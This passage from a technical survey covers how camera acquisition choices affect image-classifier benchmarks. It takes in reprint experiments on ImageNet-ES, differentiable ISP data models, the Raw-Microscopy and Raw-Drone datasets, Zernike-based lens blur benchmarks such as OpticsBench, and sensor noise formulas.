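Im, Lee and colleagues (2025) later used the same photographs in *Measurement Plasticity*. They selected several exposures whose internal representations resembled those of ordinary ImageNet pictures, then combined the classifier's predictions by vote. Their method scored 67.3% on the prints, compared with 41.7% for the best alternative that relied on auto exposure and about 65% for the best that relied on Lens. The method has a large advantage only over auto exposure, and the size of that gap depends on how well auto exposure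 worked when the original team took the photographs.

### The same prints in four new set-ups

In *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026) checked whether the result would hold for a new set of photographs. They randomly chose 20 of the 1,000 source pictures, reprinted them and photographed them with a Sony camera in their own darkroom. They used five light intensities, the same 27 manual combinations and three auto-exposed shots, and tested 12 model configurations covering the networks from the Lens experiments.

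The published description of ImageNet-ES-Diverse does not fully specify how the digital pictures were printed. Yuan and colleagues had to guess, so they varied the print size and camera framing. In the set-up closest to their reading of the original, they printed at 600 pixels per inch. A typical source picture is 500 pixels wide, so it came out about two centimetres across on a white page and filled roughly a quarter of one percent of the camera's frame. They also made large prints, each 13 centimetres wide, and photographed both sizes with a wide view and again with the lens zoomed in.

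| Set-up | Auto exposure (%) | Lens (%) | Best single setting (%) | Best setting per picture (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released benchmark, same 20 pictures | 28.43 | 49.03 | 51.46 | 74.58 |
| Small print, wide view | 53.89 | 52.33 | 55.17 | 79.17 |
| Small print, zoomed in | 60.94 | 59.50 | 60.50 | 81.33 |
| Large print, wide view | 86.31 | 85.08 | 86.67 | 94.67 |
| Large print, zoomed in | 87.61 | 87.00 | 87.25 | 95.75 |

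On the released photographs of these 20 pictures, Lens beat auto exposure by more than 20 points and led for all 12 classifier configurations. In the four new set-ups, auto exposure led by 0.6 to 1.6 points. With 20 pictures and five lights, one photograph changes a model's accuracy by a full point, so these margins are too small to show that auto exposure is better, but the disappearance of Lens's 20-point lead needs explaining. Lens still led for four or five of the 12 configurations in each new set-up, and for EfficientNet-B0 in all four.

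Enlarging the print while keeping the wide view raised accuracy under auto exposure by 32 points. Zooming in added seven points for small prints and one for large ones. The camera, lamps and source pictures stayed the same throughout, so these differences come from print size and zoom, which a reader of a benchmark would hardly notice.

Those choices can also change which classifier a developer would pick. With small prints and a wide view, a ResNet-50 trained on distorted pictures scored 64% under auto exposure, while the deeper ResNet-152 scored 34%. With large prints, ResNet-152 scored 86% and ResNet-50 scored 71%. Twenty pictures are too few to establish a general ranking of the two networks.

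Yuan and colleagues then photographed four scale models (a dog, two cars and a frog) instead of prints. They lit each in three ways, by weak reflected light, from the front and from behind, and tried 288 manual settings. Auto exposure averaged 62.50% accuracy and Lens 51.39%. Auto exposure led for eight of the 12 configurations, Lens led for two, and they tied on the other two. Each classifier was tested on only 12 combinations of object and light, so the 11-point difference is little more than one extra mistake per classifier. Like the new prints, the pilot showed no advantage for Lens, but it is too small to support much beyond that.

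### Why the lead may have disappeared

Print quality is one possible cause. The released photographs look blurrier than the new ones, and lost detail could lower accuracy and distort the confidence scores that Lens relies on. The detail might have been lost in printing, focusing, cropping or resizing.

Another possible explanation is the metering area, the part of the frame that the camera measures when it sets the exposure. Auto exposure aims for medium brightness overall. If a small picture sits on a large white page, the camera may shorten the exposure to suit the page and leave the picture too dark. Many auto-exposed photographs in the released dataset are dark, but Yuan and colleagues could not confirm the mechanism without the uncropped originals and their exposure records. A small print on white paper cannot be enough to explain this on its own, because auto exposure worked well in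 their own smallest set-up, which had the same layout and a similar metering mode.

The lighting differed too, although neither team seems to have arranged its lamps to confuse auto exposure when photographing prints. The original team also used a Canon camera. Firmware from different manufacturers may meter a scene differently, raise the ISO at different points and process the JPEG differently, and Cidon and colleagues' tests on phones are evidence that such differences can change a classifier's predictions.

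Comparing the released benchmark with its closest reconstruction slightly narrows the possible causes of the discrepancy. Lens scored almost the same on both, at 49% and 52%, while auto exposure went from 28% to 54%. Poor prints should have lowered the Lens score too, so the pattern suggests that metering and firmware caused the difference. The comparison doesn't prove this, because the camera, lens, lamps, paper and focusing method all changed at once. Recapture was supposed to avoid this problem, and it does within one team's darkroom, but two darkrooms can differ in as many ways as two hospitals.

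Choosing the exposure well could still improve accuracy. Picking the best setting for each picture and model would have raised accuracy over auto exposure by 25 points with the smallest prints and eight points with the largest. For the scale models, it would have raised accuracy to 97.92%. Part of this gain is luck, because this oracle selection relies on knowing the right label and counts as a success if just one photograph out of 27 (or 288) is classified correctly. Even so, there were often usable photographs that Lens failed to find.

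### Reporting and varying the protocol

A photograph of a printed toucan follows the laws of optics, but its difficulty for a classifier depends on incidental details of paper, framing and cropping as well as on the toucan and the camera settings under study. Yuan and colleagues recommend that benchmark builders report these details and repeat their evaluations in more than one set-up. Shared conventions would also help. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) notes that studies with real cameras establish physical causes well but often lack a common scale of severity, which makes datasets hard to compare.

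For the blood-cell laboratory, a protocol would include the objective, the lamp setting, the exposure and metering modes, the white balance, the focusing method and the rule for cropping each cell. The laboratory should keep the uncropped files, because the metering explanation could not be tested without them. It should also photograph some of the slides again with one incidental choice changed, such as how much of the frame the cell fills. If the preferred classifier changes with the framing, the first set of photographs was not a sound basis for choosing a classifier.

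## The case for simulation, starting with the camera's image processing

A laboratory that has kept its sensor's raw data can make new test images without going back to the microscope, by processing the data as another laboratory's camera would. It can then run its classifier on the results. Advocates say that an explicit model of image formation offers the control of post-hoc corruptions, because developers can change one setting at a time, and the physical faithfulness of real photographs, because they still start from real sensor readings.

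Oala and colleagues make this case for the image signal processor (ISP) in a paper released in 2022 and published in a journal in 2023. They regard differences in processing between vendors and sites as a dominant source of drift, and they expect simulation to save days or even weeks of photography. They also claim that a data model, unlike the two alternatives they compare it with, can be differentiable, so a developer can compute how a small change in each setting changes the classifier's error. This contrast is slightly overstated, because a simple corruption such as a change in brightness can be differentiable too.

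### Why processing is the easiest stage to simulate

Oala and colleagues argue that software can reproduce the camera's image signal processing (ISP) because this stage is already software inside the camera. The ISP turns numbers into other numbers, so a computer that performs the same operations with the same settings produces the same picture, apart from rounding. A simulated lens or lamp, by contrast, only approximates a physical object.

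A camera's image signal processor (ISP) is often dedicated hardware. *Dirty Pixels* (Diamond, Sitzmann and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a hardware block that works through a fixed sequence of steps. *The ISP pipeline*, part of OpenMV's manual for a range of small programmable cameras, describes sensor chips that do all the processing themselves and output only the finished picture. Speed is one reason to use dedicated circuits. When Zamazal added colour correction to the software ISP in libcamera, an open-source camera library, each frame took about 45% longer on one processor and 75% longer on another. But a circuit's arithmetic is as easy to copy as a program's, provided that somebody knows what the arithmetic is.

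The settings matter as much as the operations, and they can change between pictures. The cameras that OpenMV describes use statistics from each frame to set the exposure, amplification and white balance of the next. If the view moves from a dark room to a sunny window, the colours and brightness shift for several frames before they settle. To copy such a camera's processing exactly, a developer therefore needs the settings for the particular frame, and to simulate new scenes, also the rule that chose them.

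### The seven steps as formulas

Oala and colleagues first scale the raw readings to between 0 and 1, where x(h,w) is the reading in row h and column w. The Bayer pattern repeats in blocks of two by two pixels.

Black level correction comes first and subtracts the sensor's offset:

u(h,w) = x(h,w) − b_k

The offset b_k can differ among the four positions in a block, so this step has four settings. Subtracting a constant can remove only the average offset and leaves the random part of the noise in the picture, although Oala and colleagues describe the step as removing thermal and readout noise.

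Demosaicing then fills in the missing colours. The simplest method, bilinear interpolation, averages the nearest readings of the colour in question. At a red pixel, the missing green value is

G(h,w) = ¼ [u(h−1,w) + u(h+1,w) + u(h,w−1) + u(h,w+1)]

Red and blue readings are sparser, so a missing value is the average of either two or four neighbours. (The paper's appendix swaps the weights for green with those for red and blue, but the published code, *raw2logit / processing /pipeline_torch.py*, has them the right way round.) Averaging across an edge softens it and leaves coloured fringes, as OpenMV's *Debayering* explains. Better methods reduce both faults but need more arithmetic, and the data model offers two of them. Malvar's method corrects the bilinear estimate with information from the other colours, and Menon's estimates the direction of an edge and interpolates along it.

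White balance multiplies each colour c by a gain g_c:

u_c → g_c · u_c

Colour correction mixes the three colours with a 3 × 3 matrix M:

(R′, G′, B′)ᵀ = M (R, G, B)ᵀ

Suppose the first row of M gives R′ = 1.6R − 0.4G − 0.2B. A grey pixel keeps its value because the three weights add up to 1. A strongly red pixel with values (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) gets a new red value of 1.22, and a strongly green one with (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) gets −0.18. Neither number is a valid brightness, so a later step has to deal with them.

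Sharpening works on brightness alone. The program converts each pixel to one brightness value, Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B, and two values for colour. It then applies

Y′(h,w) = 5Y(h,w) − Y(h−1,w) − Y(h+1,w) − Y(h,w−1) − Y(h,w+1)

In a uniform area this changes nothing, since 5 − 4 = 1. At an edge between brightness 0.4 and 0.6, the pixel on the dark side drops to 0.2 and the one on the bright side rises to 0.8, so the step becomes three times as large. The alternative, unsharp masking, blurs a copy of the picture and adds the difference between the original and the copy:

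Y′ = Y + a (Y − blur(Y))

with a = 1 by default.

Denoising replaces each pixel's brightness with a value computed from the pixel and its neighbours. The Gaussian version takes a weighted average, with a weight of 0.62 for the pixel itself, 0.08 for each of the four nearest neighbours and 0.01 for each diagonal neighbour. The median version takes the middle value of the nine pixels in a 3 × 3 square, which removes a single wrong value instead of spreading it to neighbouring pixels.

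Sharpening amplifies noise, and the Gaussian version only partly reverses this. If the noise is independent from pixel to pixel, the sharpening filter multiplies its standard deviation by √(5² + 4) ≈ 5.4, and the Gaussian average afterwards reduces the factor to about 2.8. The factors are lower in a real picture because demosaicing has already smoothed the noise somewhat.

Gamma correction comes last. The program clips every value to the range from 0 to 1, so that 1.22 becomes 1 and −0.18 becomes 0, and then computes

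v = u^(1/γ)

with γ = 2.2. This brightens dark areas much more than bright ones.

### What the steps do to noise

The gamma curve shows why it matters whether noise enters before or after processing. Take a dark pixel with a linear intensity of 0.04 and a bright one with 0.64, and give both the same small amount of noise, with a standard deviation of 0.002. The slope of the curve determines how much of it reaches the finished picture:

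dv/du = (1/γ) u^(1/γ − 1)

| | Dark pixel | Bright pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Linear intensity | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Brightness after gamma | 0.23 | 0.82 |
| Slope of the curve | 2.63 | 0.58 |
| Noise of 0.002 added before gamma | 0.00526 | 0.00116 |
| Noise of 0.002 added to the finished picture | 0.002 | 0.002 |

Noise that enters before gamma correction comes out about 4.5 times larger in the dark pixel than in the bright one. Adding Gaussian noise of the same strength everywhere in the finished image makes the noise equal in both pixels. At the same overall noise level, a classifier that relies on fine texture in a dark cell nucleus would therefore be tested with less noise in that nucleus than the camera would produce.

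The example assumes equal noise in the two pixels, which is realistic for read noise but not for shot noise. Shot noise grows with the square root of the light, so it is four times larger in the bright pixel before gamma correction. After gamma correction, the dark pixel has only about 13% more noise than the bright one. Adding uniform noise to a finished picture therefore imitates the strength of the noise fairly well in a well-lit scene, but poorly in a dim scene, where read noise dominates.

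Demosaicing affects the pattern in the same way in both cases. An interpolated green value is the average of four measured neighbours. If the noise in each neighbour is independent and has standard deviation σ, the noise in the average has standard deviation σ/2 and a correlation of 0.5 with the noise in each neighbour. The finished picture therefore has a faint checkerboard of noisier and quieter pixels, with errors that spread over small patches. Adding independent noise to a finished picture produces neither the checkerboard nor the patches. Colour correction also links errors across colours by mixing an error in one colour into the other two.

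A developer without raw data could imitate some of this by undoing the gamma curve, adding noise and applying the curve again. The more processing steps a program undoes before corrupting the image, the closer it comes to estimating the raw data, so the boundary between post-hoc corruption and simulation is gradual.

### Twelve data models from one raw image

Oala and colleagues use the term static data model for a fixed chain of these seven steps. They kept black level, white balance, colour correction and gamma constant and varied the algorithms for the other three steps:

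| Step | Options |
|---|---|
| Demosaicing | Bilinear, Malvar, Menon |
| Sharpening | Sharpening filter, unsharp masking |
| Denoising | Gaussian, median |

There are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations, so one raw image yields twelve pictures of the same cell with the same label. The grid also makes causes easier to separate. The switch from bilinear to Malvar demosaicing appears four times, once for each pairing of sharpening with denoising, so an engineer can check whether the switch always does harm or does so only with certain pairings. Two real cameras would differ in all three steps at once, which would make this harder to check. Oala and colleagues trained a blood-cell classifier on each of the twelve versions and tested it on all of them. Accuracy fell by about two percentage points on average.

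The twelve combinations are examples and do not copy any particular camera. They use public Python libraries, mostly with default settings, and a manufacturer's denoising may look quite different. Because the colour settings stay fixed, they also don't cover microscopes whose pictures are yellower or darker. Both gaps are easy to narrow. *Raw Image Pipeline*, Aversa's code for the static model, includes four more denoising methods, which would bring the number of combinations to 36. Users can also change the gains, add steps or reorder them.

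### Making the steps differentiable

With a static data model, a developer can compare settings only by trying them one after another. Oala and colleagues also built a parametrised data model, in which every step has adjustable numbers, written together as θ. For one choice of these numbers it reproduces a static model:

Φ_para(x_RAW, θ_stat) = Φ_stat(x_RAW)

This static model combines bilinear demosaicing, the sharpening filter and Gaussian denoising. All three are convolutions, so each output pixel is a weighted sum of nearby input pixels, and the weights can serve as settings. A median filter has no weights to adjust. Malvar's method would also have been possible, since the open-source package *pytorch debayer* computes it as a set of convolutions over 5 × 5 pixels.

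The model defined in the paper has 78 adjustable parameters: four black levels, 27 demosaicing weights, three white balance gains, nine colour matrix entries, nine sharpening weights, 25 denoising weights and one gamma value. In the code, it does not match the static model exactly because the two handle image borders slightly differently.

Training a neural network already involves computing how its loss L, a number that measures its error, changes with each value in the input picture. The chain rule of calculus carries this calculation backwards through gamma correction, denoising and every earlier step. For a white balance gain, the result is

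∂L/∂g_c = Σ_{h,w} (∂L/∂u′_c(h,w)) · u_c(h,w)

where u_c is the value before the gain and u′_c the value after it. The sum says that a gain matters most where the colour is strong and the classifier is sensitive. One backward pass gives the gradient for all 78 numbers, while testing each number separately would require at least 78 further runs. A developer can then follow the gradient towards settings that raise the classifier's error, in order to find weaknesses, or towards settings that lower it.

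Clipping interferes with this. If a bright pixel reaches the last step with a value of 1.2, clipping reduces it to 1, just as it would if a slightly lower gain had made the value 1.19. Because the pixel's output does not change, it contributes nothing to the gradient for the gain. If a bad setting pushes a whole picture to white or black, the gradients for the first six steps all become zero, and a search that relies on them has no direction for correcting the setting.

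Oala and colleagues call their model differentiable almost everywhere because the clipping function has a slope everywhere except at exactly 0 and 1, and they assume that values land on those two points with probability zero. The claim is correct even though the slope is zero below 0 and above 1, but in practice a zero slope gives a search no direction to follow.

A second difficulty is that the slope of the gamma curve grows without limit as the intensity approaches zero. The code in *raw2logit/processing/pipeline_torch.py* therefore clips values at 0.00001 instead of 0. Just above that bound the slope is still about 240, compared with 0.58 for the bright pixel in the noise example. A few nearly black pixels above the bound can thus have a large influence on the gradient, while those below it have none.

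### Two datasets with raw data

A data model needs raw images with labels. Oala and colleagues found no public collection that had both labels and a full record of the measurement conditions, so they made two. Newer raw collections include the one that accompanies *Towards RAW Object Detection in Diverse Conditions* (2025), which covers difficult light and weather.

Raw-Microscopy contains 940 images of single white blood cells, each 256 × 256 pixels, taken with the microscope described earlier. The sensor records 16 bits per pixel. The team focused at the position where the pixel values varied most, and found that the image shifted by 0.4 pixels per hour. To simulate a Bayer mosaic, they rescaled each colour to match the measured transmission of real Bayer filters. The simulated mosaic may still be cleaner than a real one because the team photographed one colour at a time. This avoids cross-talk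 between the colours, which Diamond and colleagues list among the flaws of raw readings.

A trained cytologist assigned the images to nine classes. Typical lymphocytes make up 24% of them and segmented neutrophils 23%, while another 17% show debris or burst cells. The team deliberately looked for rare types, but the dataset still has only 18 basophils and eight band neutrophils. When Oala and colleagues split the data into five parts for testing, each part had one or two band neutrophils on average, so the results provide little information about that type.

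All the slides came from one supplier and were photographed under one microscope with the same lighting, so differences among the twelve processed versions can come only from the processing. However, the dataset has no pictures from a second microscope, so researchers cannot use it alone to check whether a simulated second laboratory resembles a real one.

Raw-Drone is for a different task, in which the model marks every pixel that belongs to a car. The team took the images, which have a real Bayer mosaic, from a DJI Mavic 2 Pro drone at 250 metres, where one pixel covers six centimetres of ground. They chose a small lens opening, f/8, to imitate the sharpness of high-resolution satellite images. Using a target on the ground, they measured a PSF 12.5 micrometres across, or about five pixels.

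The drone's calibration also includes its gain, 0.528 units of the 12-bit reading per electron. A reading of 1,000 units above the black level therefore corresponds to about 1,900 electrons, with shot noise of about 44 electrons, or 23 units. Nobody can make that calculation for an ordinary picture from the web, so anyone simulating dimmer light has to guess how much noise to add.

The drone collection's 548 images are tiles from only 12 photographs, and Oala and colleagues split the tiles at random between training and testing. Most photographs probably contributed tiles to both, which makes the test easier than one using photographs from a flight over a new place.

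Both datasets also include six further brightness levels per image, 8,928 images in total. Oala and colleagues call these variations "measured" on their download page, but according to the paper's documentation, software generated them using a physical model of the calibrated sensor. Because these dim exposures are simulated, they are not independent evidence that the simulation of dim light is accurate.

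### Estimating raw data from finished pictures

Few labelled datasets include raw sensor data, but developers could try to estimate it from finished images by running the ISP backwards. If the estimates were accurate enough, developers could apply data models to ImageNet and hospital archives.

Some steps are easy to reverse when the settings are known. Raising a value to the power γ undoes gamma correction, division undoes white balance, and multiplying by the inverse of M undoes colour correction. Demosaicing can be reversible too. One method in Kornia, an image-processing library, keeps the measured values unchanged and interpolates only the missing ones, so discarding the interpolated values restores the mosaic.

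Other steps destroy information:

- Clipping turns every value above 1 into 1, and no calculation can determine which value it was.
- A median filter can replace an unusual pixel with a neighbour's value and leave no trace of the original.
- Rounding to the usual 256 levels merges many readings. Near white, one level in the finished picture spans about 35 levels of a 12-bit sensor.
- JPEG compression discards more detail, mostly in fine texture.

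Unknown settings cause a separate problem, because different sensor readings can produce the same finished brightness. A finished brightness of 0.73 corresponds to a linear value of 0.5, which could be a reading of 0.5 with a gain of 1 or a reading of 0.25 with a gain of 2. The second reading comes from half as much light, so it has relatively more shot noise.

In 2019, Brooks and colleagues used this approach to train a network that removes noise from raw photographs. They "unprocessed" ordinary pictures into estimated raw data. Oala and colleagues report that the resulting network had 14–38% lower error, ran 9–18 times as fast and also worked on other sensors. Nam and colleagues (2022) improved the estimates by storing a sample of raw values with each picture, which the method selects according to the picture's content. The camera has to save those values when it takes the picture, so the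 method cannot be used on existing archives. Both teams acknowledge that their reconstructions are imperfect.

Oala and colleagues conclude that estimated raw data are not physically faithful and therefore unsuitable for their purpose. Their own definition, however, allows an estimate to be faithful if the sensor could have delivered that reading, even if it recorded a different one. A better objection is that denoising has usually removed much of the noise before anyone estimates the raw data. The estimate is then too clean to be a typical reading, and the developer has to add simulated noise for a sensor whose gain is often unknown. These errors may hardly matter for a test of how a classifier reacts to a different white balance, but they matter a good deal for a test of noise in dim light or texture in bright areas, which depends on the missing information.

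### What a processing model needs and what it leaves out

Oala and colleagues consider access to raw data a mild requirement. They note that large microscope manufacturers such as Zeiss and Hamamatsu provide it, as do the leading phone makers. But users have to turn this option on before taking the images. A laboratory that has stored only processed images for ten years would have to start a new collection or rely on estimates.

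It is harder to find out how the target camera processes images. A raw file typically records part of the processing, and Aversa's code includes a function that reads the black level, white balance gains and colour matrix from the file. The function does not read the algorithms for demosaicing, sharpening and denoising, the three steps that distinguish the twelve data models. When the manufacturer keeps those algorithms secret, the developer has to guess. If the camera can save the same exposure as both a raw file and a processed picture, the developer can partly check the data model by running the raw file through it and comparing the result with the camera's picture. The developer also needs to consider compression, which Oala and colleagues left out of their model, partly because earlier research had already examined its effects.

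Even a perfect copy of another laboratory's ISP would leave the lens and sensor unchanged. However a developer processes the drone images, they all come from a lens that spreads each point of light over about five pixels and a sensor with one particular gain. To extend their data models beyond the ISP, Oala and colleagues suggest combining them with simulations from lens design.

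## Simulating lenses and sensors

Lens design software predicts a lens's blur from the shape, spacing and glass of its elements. Developers can use the same calculation to simulate the images a different lens would have produced. They can also simulate a different sensor, since a short statistical formula describes most of its noise.

### From wavefront to blur

A point of light sends out spherical waves. A perfect lens would reshape them into waves that converge on one point of the sensor, but a real lens delays some parts of each wave more than others. The wavefront error W is this delay, expressed as a distance, at each position in the exit pupil, the opening through which light leaves the lens. Optical engineers write it as a sum of Zernike polynomials, a standard set of shapes on a circle:

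W(ρ, φ) = λ · Σ_i A_i Z_i(ρ, φ)

Here ρ is the distance from the centre of the pupil (0 to 1), φ is the angle around it, and λ is the wavelength of the light. A_i is the amount of shape Z_i, measured in wavelengths. Setting every A_i except one to zero gives a pure aberration, or lens fault:

| Aberration | Zernike polynomial | What happens to a point of light |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus | 2ρ² − 1 | It becomes a round spot |
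| Astigmatism | ρ² cos 2φ | It becomes a cross, or a line if the lens is also slightly out of focus |
| Coma | (3ρ³ − 2ρ) cos φ | It grows a tail on one side, like a comet |
| Spherical aberration | 6ρ⁴ − 6ρ² + 1 | It keeps a bright core but gains a halo |
| Trefoil | ρ³ cos 3φ | It becomes a three-pointed star |

To turn W into blur, a program first writes down the pupil function

P(x, y) = C(x, y) · exp(−2πi W(x, y)/λ)

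where C is 1 inside the opening and 0 outside, and the exponential expresses the delay as a shift in the wave's phase. Each point on the sensor receives light from the whole pupil. The distance the light travels to get there changes steadily from one side of the pupil to the other, and adding up waves whose phases change in this way amounts to a Fourier transform. Since a sensor responds to intensity, the squared magnitude of the wave, the PSF is

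h = |F{P}|²

scaled so that its values add up to 1. The program then convolves the image with h. In other words, it replaces every point with a copy of h of the same total brightness and adds up the copies.

With pure defocus and A = 0.25, light from the edge of the pupil arrives half a wavelength out of step with light from the centre, so the two cancel in the middle of the spot. Summed over the whole pupil, the light there has (sin(2πA) / (2πA))² of the brightness a perfect lens would give, or 41%. With A = 0.5, the middle of the spot is completely dark.

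Blur also depends on colour. A delay of 137.5 nanometres is a quarter of a wavelength for green light at 550 nanometres, but 0.31 of a wavelength for blue at 450 and 0.21 for red at 650. The same defocus reduces the peak brightness of a point's image to 24% of its in-focus value in blue, 41% in green and 53% in red. Glass also bends blue light more strongly than red, so the delay itself changes with colour. Together these effects, called chromatic aberration, put coloured fringes on white edges.

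Light that reaches the edge of the picture crosses the lens at an angle, which usually adds coma and astigmatism, so one PSF cannot describe a whole photograph. *Unsupervised Imaging Inverse Problems with Diffusion Distribution Matching* (2025) uses an 8 × 8 grid of PSFs for a Canon 24 mm lens at its widest aperture. Its photographs of a car park, taken at a smaller aperture (f/5.6), are sharp but still have colour fringes away from the centre.

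### OpticsBench

Hendrycks and Dietterich's defocus corruption spreads each point into a disk that is the same in all three colours. *Classification robustness to common optical aberrations* (Müller, Braun and Keuper, 2023) tests whether networks that are robust to this blur are also robust to the blur of real aberrations. Its benchmark, OpticsBench, groups eight Zernike shapes into four related pairs, each treated as one corruption: astigmatism, coma, trefoil, and defocus with spherical aberration. For each corruption, each image receives one of the two shapes at random. Applying the four corruptions at five severities to the 50,000 ImageNet validation images gives one million test images.

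Comparing blur shapes is fair only if the amount of blur is the same. Müller and colleagues therefore matched each PSF to the disk of the same severity by adjusting its Zernike coefficient in steps of 0.1 wavelengths. They compared how much contrast the two blurs left in fine stripes running in four directions and how similar each of two standard test charts looked under the two blurs, then kept the coefficient that gave the best overall fit. They acknowledge that real lenses usually blur less than the harsher levels do, so those results are closer to an upper limit.

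They tested 70 networks and measured how far the rankings agreed using Kendall's coefficient,

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The network rankings under the disk and the optical blurs had an average agreement coefficient of 0.276. Ties aside, two networks kept their order about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The coefficient counts every swap equally, even between networks with almost the same accuracy, so it does not measure how much accuracy a developer would lose by using the disk to choose a network.

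The same team extended the work in *Examining the Impact of Optical Aberrations to Image Classification and Object Detection* (Müller, Braun and Keuper, 2025), using newer versions of many networks. At the fourth severity, excluding networks specially trained to resist corruption, agreement with the disk was 0.34 for astigmatism, 0.36 for defocus and spherical aberration, 0.29 for trefoil and only 0.06 for coma. Agreement was also weak to moderate when they compared one of the optical blurs with the others, so any single blur shape, not just the disk, is a poor guide to the rest.

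The 2023 work also introduced OpticsAugment, a training method that blurs each training image with a randomly chosen optical PSF and mixes the result with the original in random proportions. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it raised ResNeXt50's average OpticsBench accuracy from 28.4% to 50.1%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 77.4% to 75.6%. The network also gained 6.8 points on common corruptions. Across the five networks tested, the gain was usually smallest for the disk blur, the only blur in the test that was not used in training.

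OpticsAugment's advantage was much smaller on full ImageNet. In the 2025 results, a plain ResNet-50 averaged 33.2% accuracy on OpticsBench, compared with 41.7% for one trained with OpticsAugment and 40.8% for one trained with AugMix, a general method that has no lens model. The AugMix network was more accurate on clean images, at 77.5% to 74.2%. The comparison is rough, because the OpticsAugment network had a short, simple training run and the AugMix network's full training recipe is not public.

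### Blur from real lens designs

A real lens mixes many aberrations, and the mixture depends on its design. *Towards Universal Computational Aberration Correction in Photographic Cameras* (2026) argues that manufacturable lenses are a better basis for tests than random Zernike mixtures, and uses software to design large numbers of such lenses.

Müller and colleagues built LensCorruptions, the second benchmark in their 2025 work, from 718 published lens designs. They traced rays through each lens to find its wavefront error, then computed point spread functions (PSFs) for three wavelengths at five distances from the centre of the frame. They sorted the lenses by sharpness, picked 100 at even intervals and applied their blur to images from the 100-label subset.

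Twelve classifiers averaged 81.0% accuracy on clean pictures, 67.8% on LensCorruptions and 48.3% on OpticsBench. They lost 10.2 points in the centre of the frame and another 7.4 towards the edge. A classifier that does well on a part in the middle of a factory camera's view could therefore do worse when the part is in a corner.

A large Vision Transformer came first of the twelve networks on OpticsBench but sixth on LensCorruptions, where a large ConvNeXt came first. The rankings may differ because of the blur's strength as well as its shape, since OpticsBench blurs images far more.

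Lens quality correlated strongly with average accuracy (0.86), but this result depends on assumed pixel sizes. The ImageNet pictures came without sensor information, so the team had to choose a pixel size for each lens. They set it so that the finest stripes the pixels can record are those at which the lens still passes 20% of the contrast. A blurrier lens therefore gets larger pixels, which removes part of the difference between lenses before testing. A developer who knows the real pixel size can avoid this problem.

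Simulated lens faults can raise a model's score as well as lower it. The survey *Surround-View Fisheye Optics in Computer Vision and Simulation* (2024) describes an experiment in which simulating a simple three-element lens cut the average precision of object detection in road scenes from 61% to 54–55%. The choice of lens approximation made little difference. In another experiment, most of the scores from six networks were higher with a lens error of −0.5 wavelengths than on the original pictures.

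### Blur comes before processing

OpticsBench and LensCorruptions both blur finished images and don't simulate sensor noise or the image signal processor (ISP). In a camera, the lens blurs the light before the sensor adds noise and the ISP processes the signal. Applying a point spread function (PSF) to a finished image therefore reproduces lens blur only partly, because the blur may have the right shape but the wrong brightness.

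Suppose blur mixes equal amounts of light from a dark area with a linear intensity of 0.04 and a bright area with 0.64. The sensor receives 0.34, which gamma correction turns into 0.61. If a program instead blurs the finished picture, it averages the gamma-corrected values, 0.23 and 0.82, and gets 0.52. That corresponds to a linear intensity of 0.24, almost a third less light than the sensor would receive.

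Simulating lens blur on a finished picture causes larger errors in highlights. Suppose a reflection is ten times as bright as the sensor can record, and a lens spreads it evenly over ten pixels. In a real camera, all ten pixels reach the maximum value of 1. In the finished picture, the reflection is a single pixel already clipped to 1, so blurring it produces ten pixels of 0.1. Blurring a finished picture also smooths away noise that a real camera would have added after the blur.

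Lee, Kim and Cho (2026), in *Realistic Compound-Lens Defocus Blur Synthesis*, apply blur, noise and image processing in the right order. They start with a sharp raw image and apply only demosaicing, white balance and colour correction, so that the values remain proportional to light. They trace rays through one of 700 lens designs, fit Zernike polynomials to the wavefront error and compute PSFs for different distances. They then blur the image, add noise and apply the rest of the ISP. Their aim was to train deblurring networks, and they report that these images worked better for training across different cameras than existing real or synthetic datasets.

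They also argue for simulation over real pairs of sharp and blurred photographs, because changing the aperture between shots often shifts the picture or alters its brightness, and the supposedly sharp photograph may be slightly out of focus.

Raw data still contains the blur of the original lens, and any simulated blur combines with it. For roughly bell-shaped PSFs, the total width is the square root of the sum of the squared widths. Adding a blur 3 pixels wide to an image whose lens already spreads each point over 5 pixels gives a total of √(5² + 3²) ≈ 5.8 pixels. A developer can therefore imitate a worse lens by adding blur, but imitating a better one would require sharpening, which amplifies noise.

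### How far out of focus

A lens with focal length f brings light from a point at distance d together at a distance s behind the lens, where

1/f = 1/d + 1/s

When a 50 mm lens is focused at 2 m, the sensor is 51.28 mm behind it. Light from a point at 4 m converges 50.63 mm behind the lens, then spreads for another 0.65 mm before it reaches the sensor. At f/2 the lens opening is 50/2 = 25 mm wide, so the cone of light narrows from 25 mm to a point over 50.63 mm. It then widens at the same rate, so the blur on the sensor is 25 × 0.65/50.63 ≈ 0.32 mm wide.

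In general, with the lens focused at distance U and an aperture number N, the diameter of the blur is

D = f² |d − U| / (N d (U − f))

Dividing by the pixel size gives the blur in pixels. With 4-micrometre pixels, the point at 4 m becomes a spot 80 pixels wide at f/2 and 10 pixels wide (0.04 mm) at f/16. The blur levels off with distance, so at f/2 even a star would cover only about 160 pixels.

This formula treats light as straight rays and ignores diffraction, the spreading of waves at a narrow opening. For green light at f/16, diffraction alone turns a point into a spot about 21 micrometres, or five pixels, across. The formula is therefore reliable for the 80-pixel blur but less so for the 10-pixel blur, for which the wavefront calculation is a better choice.

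The formula lets an engineer test a classifier at the blur a planned camera would produce, which ImageNet-C's severity levels do not. Applying it to an ordinary photograph requires software to estimate the distance to each part of the scene.

### From light to sensor readings

The aperture also controls how much light reaches the sensor. If E is the brightness of the image that the lens would form at f/1 and t is the exposure time, the average number of electrons that light releases in a pixel is

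S = k · E · t / N²

where k combines the area of the pixel with the share of photons it converts. The raw reading then follows in three steps:

n ~ Poisson(S + δt)

q = min(n, n_full) + r, with r ~ Normal(0, σ²)

x = round(clip(g·q + b))

The first line covers shot noise and the electrons released by heat at a rate δ. The second limits the charge to n_full, the most a pixel can hold, and adds read noise with standard deviation σ. In the third, g is the gain, which is proportional to the ISO setting, and b is the black level. A 12-bit sensor clips the result to between 0 and 4,095 and rounds it to a whole number (quantisation).

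Below saturation, and leaving out the small rounding error, the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is

SNR = S / √(S + δt + σ²)

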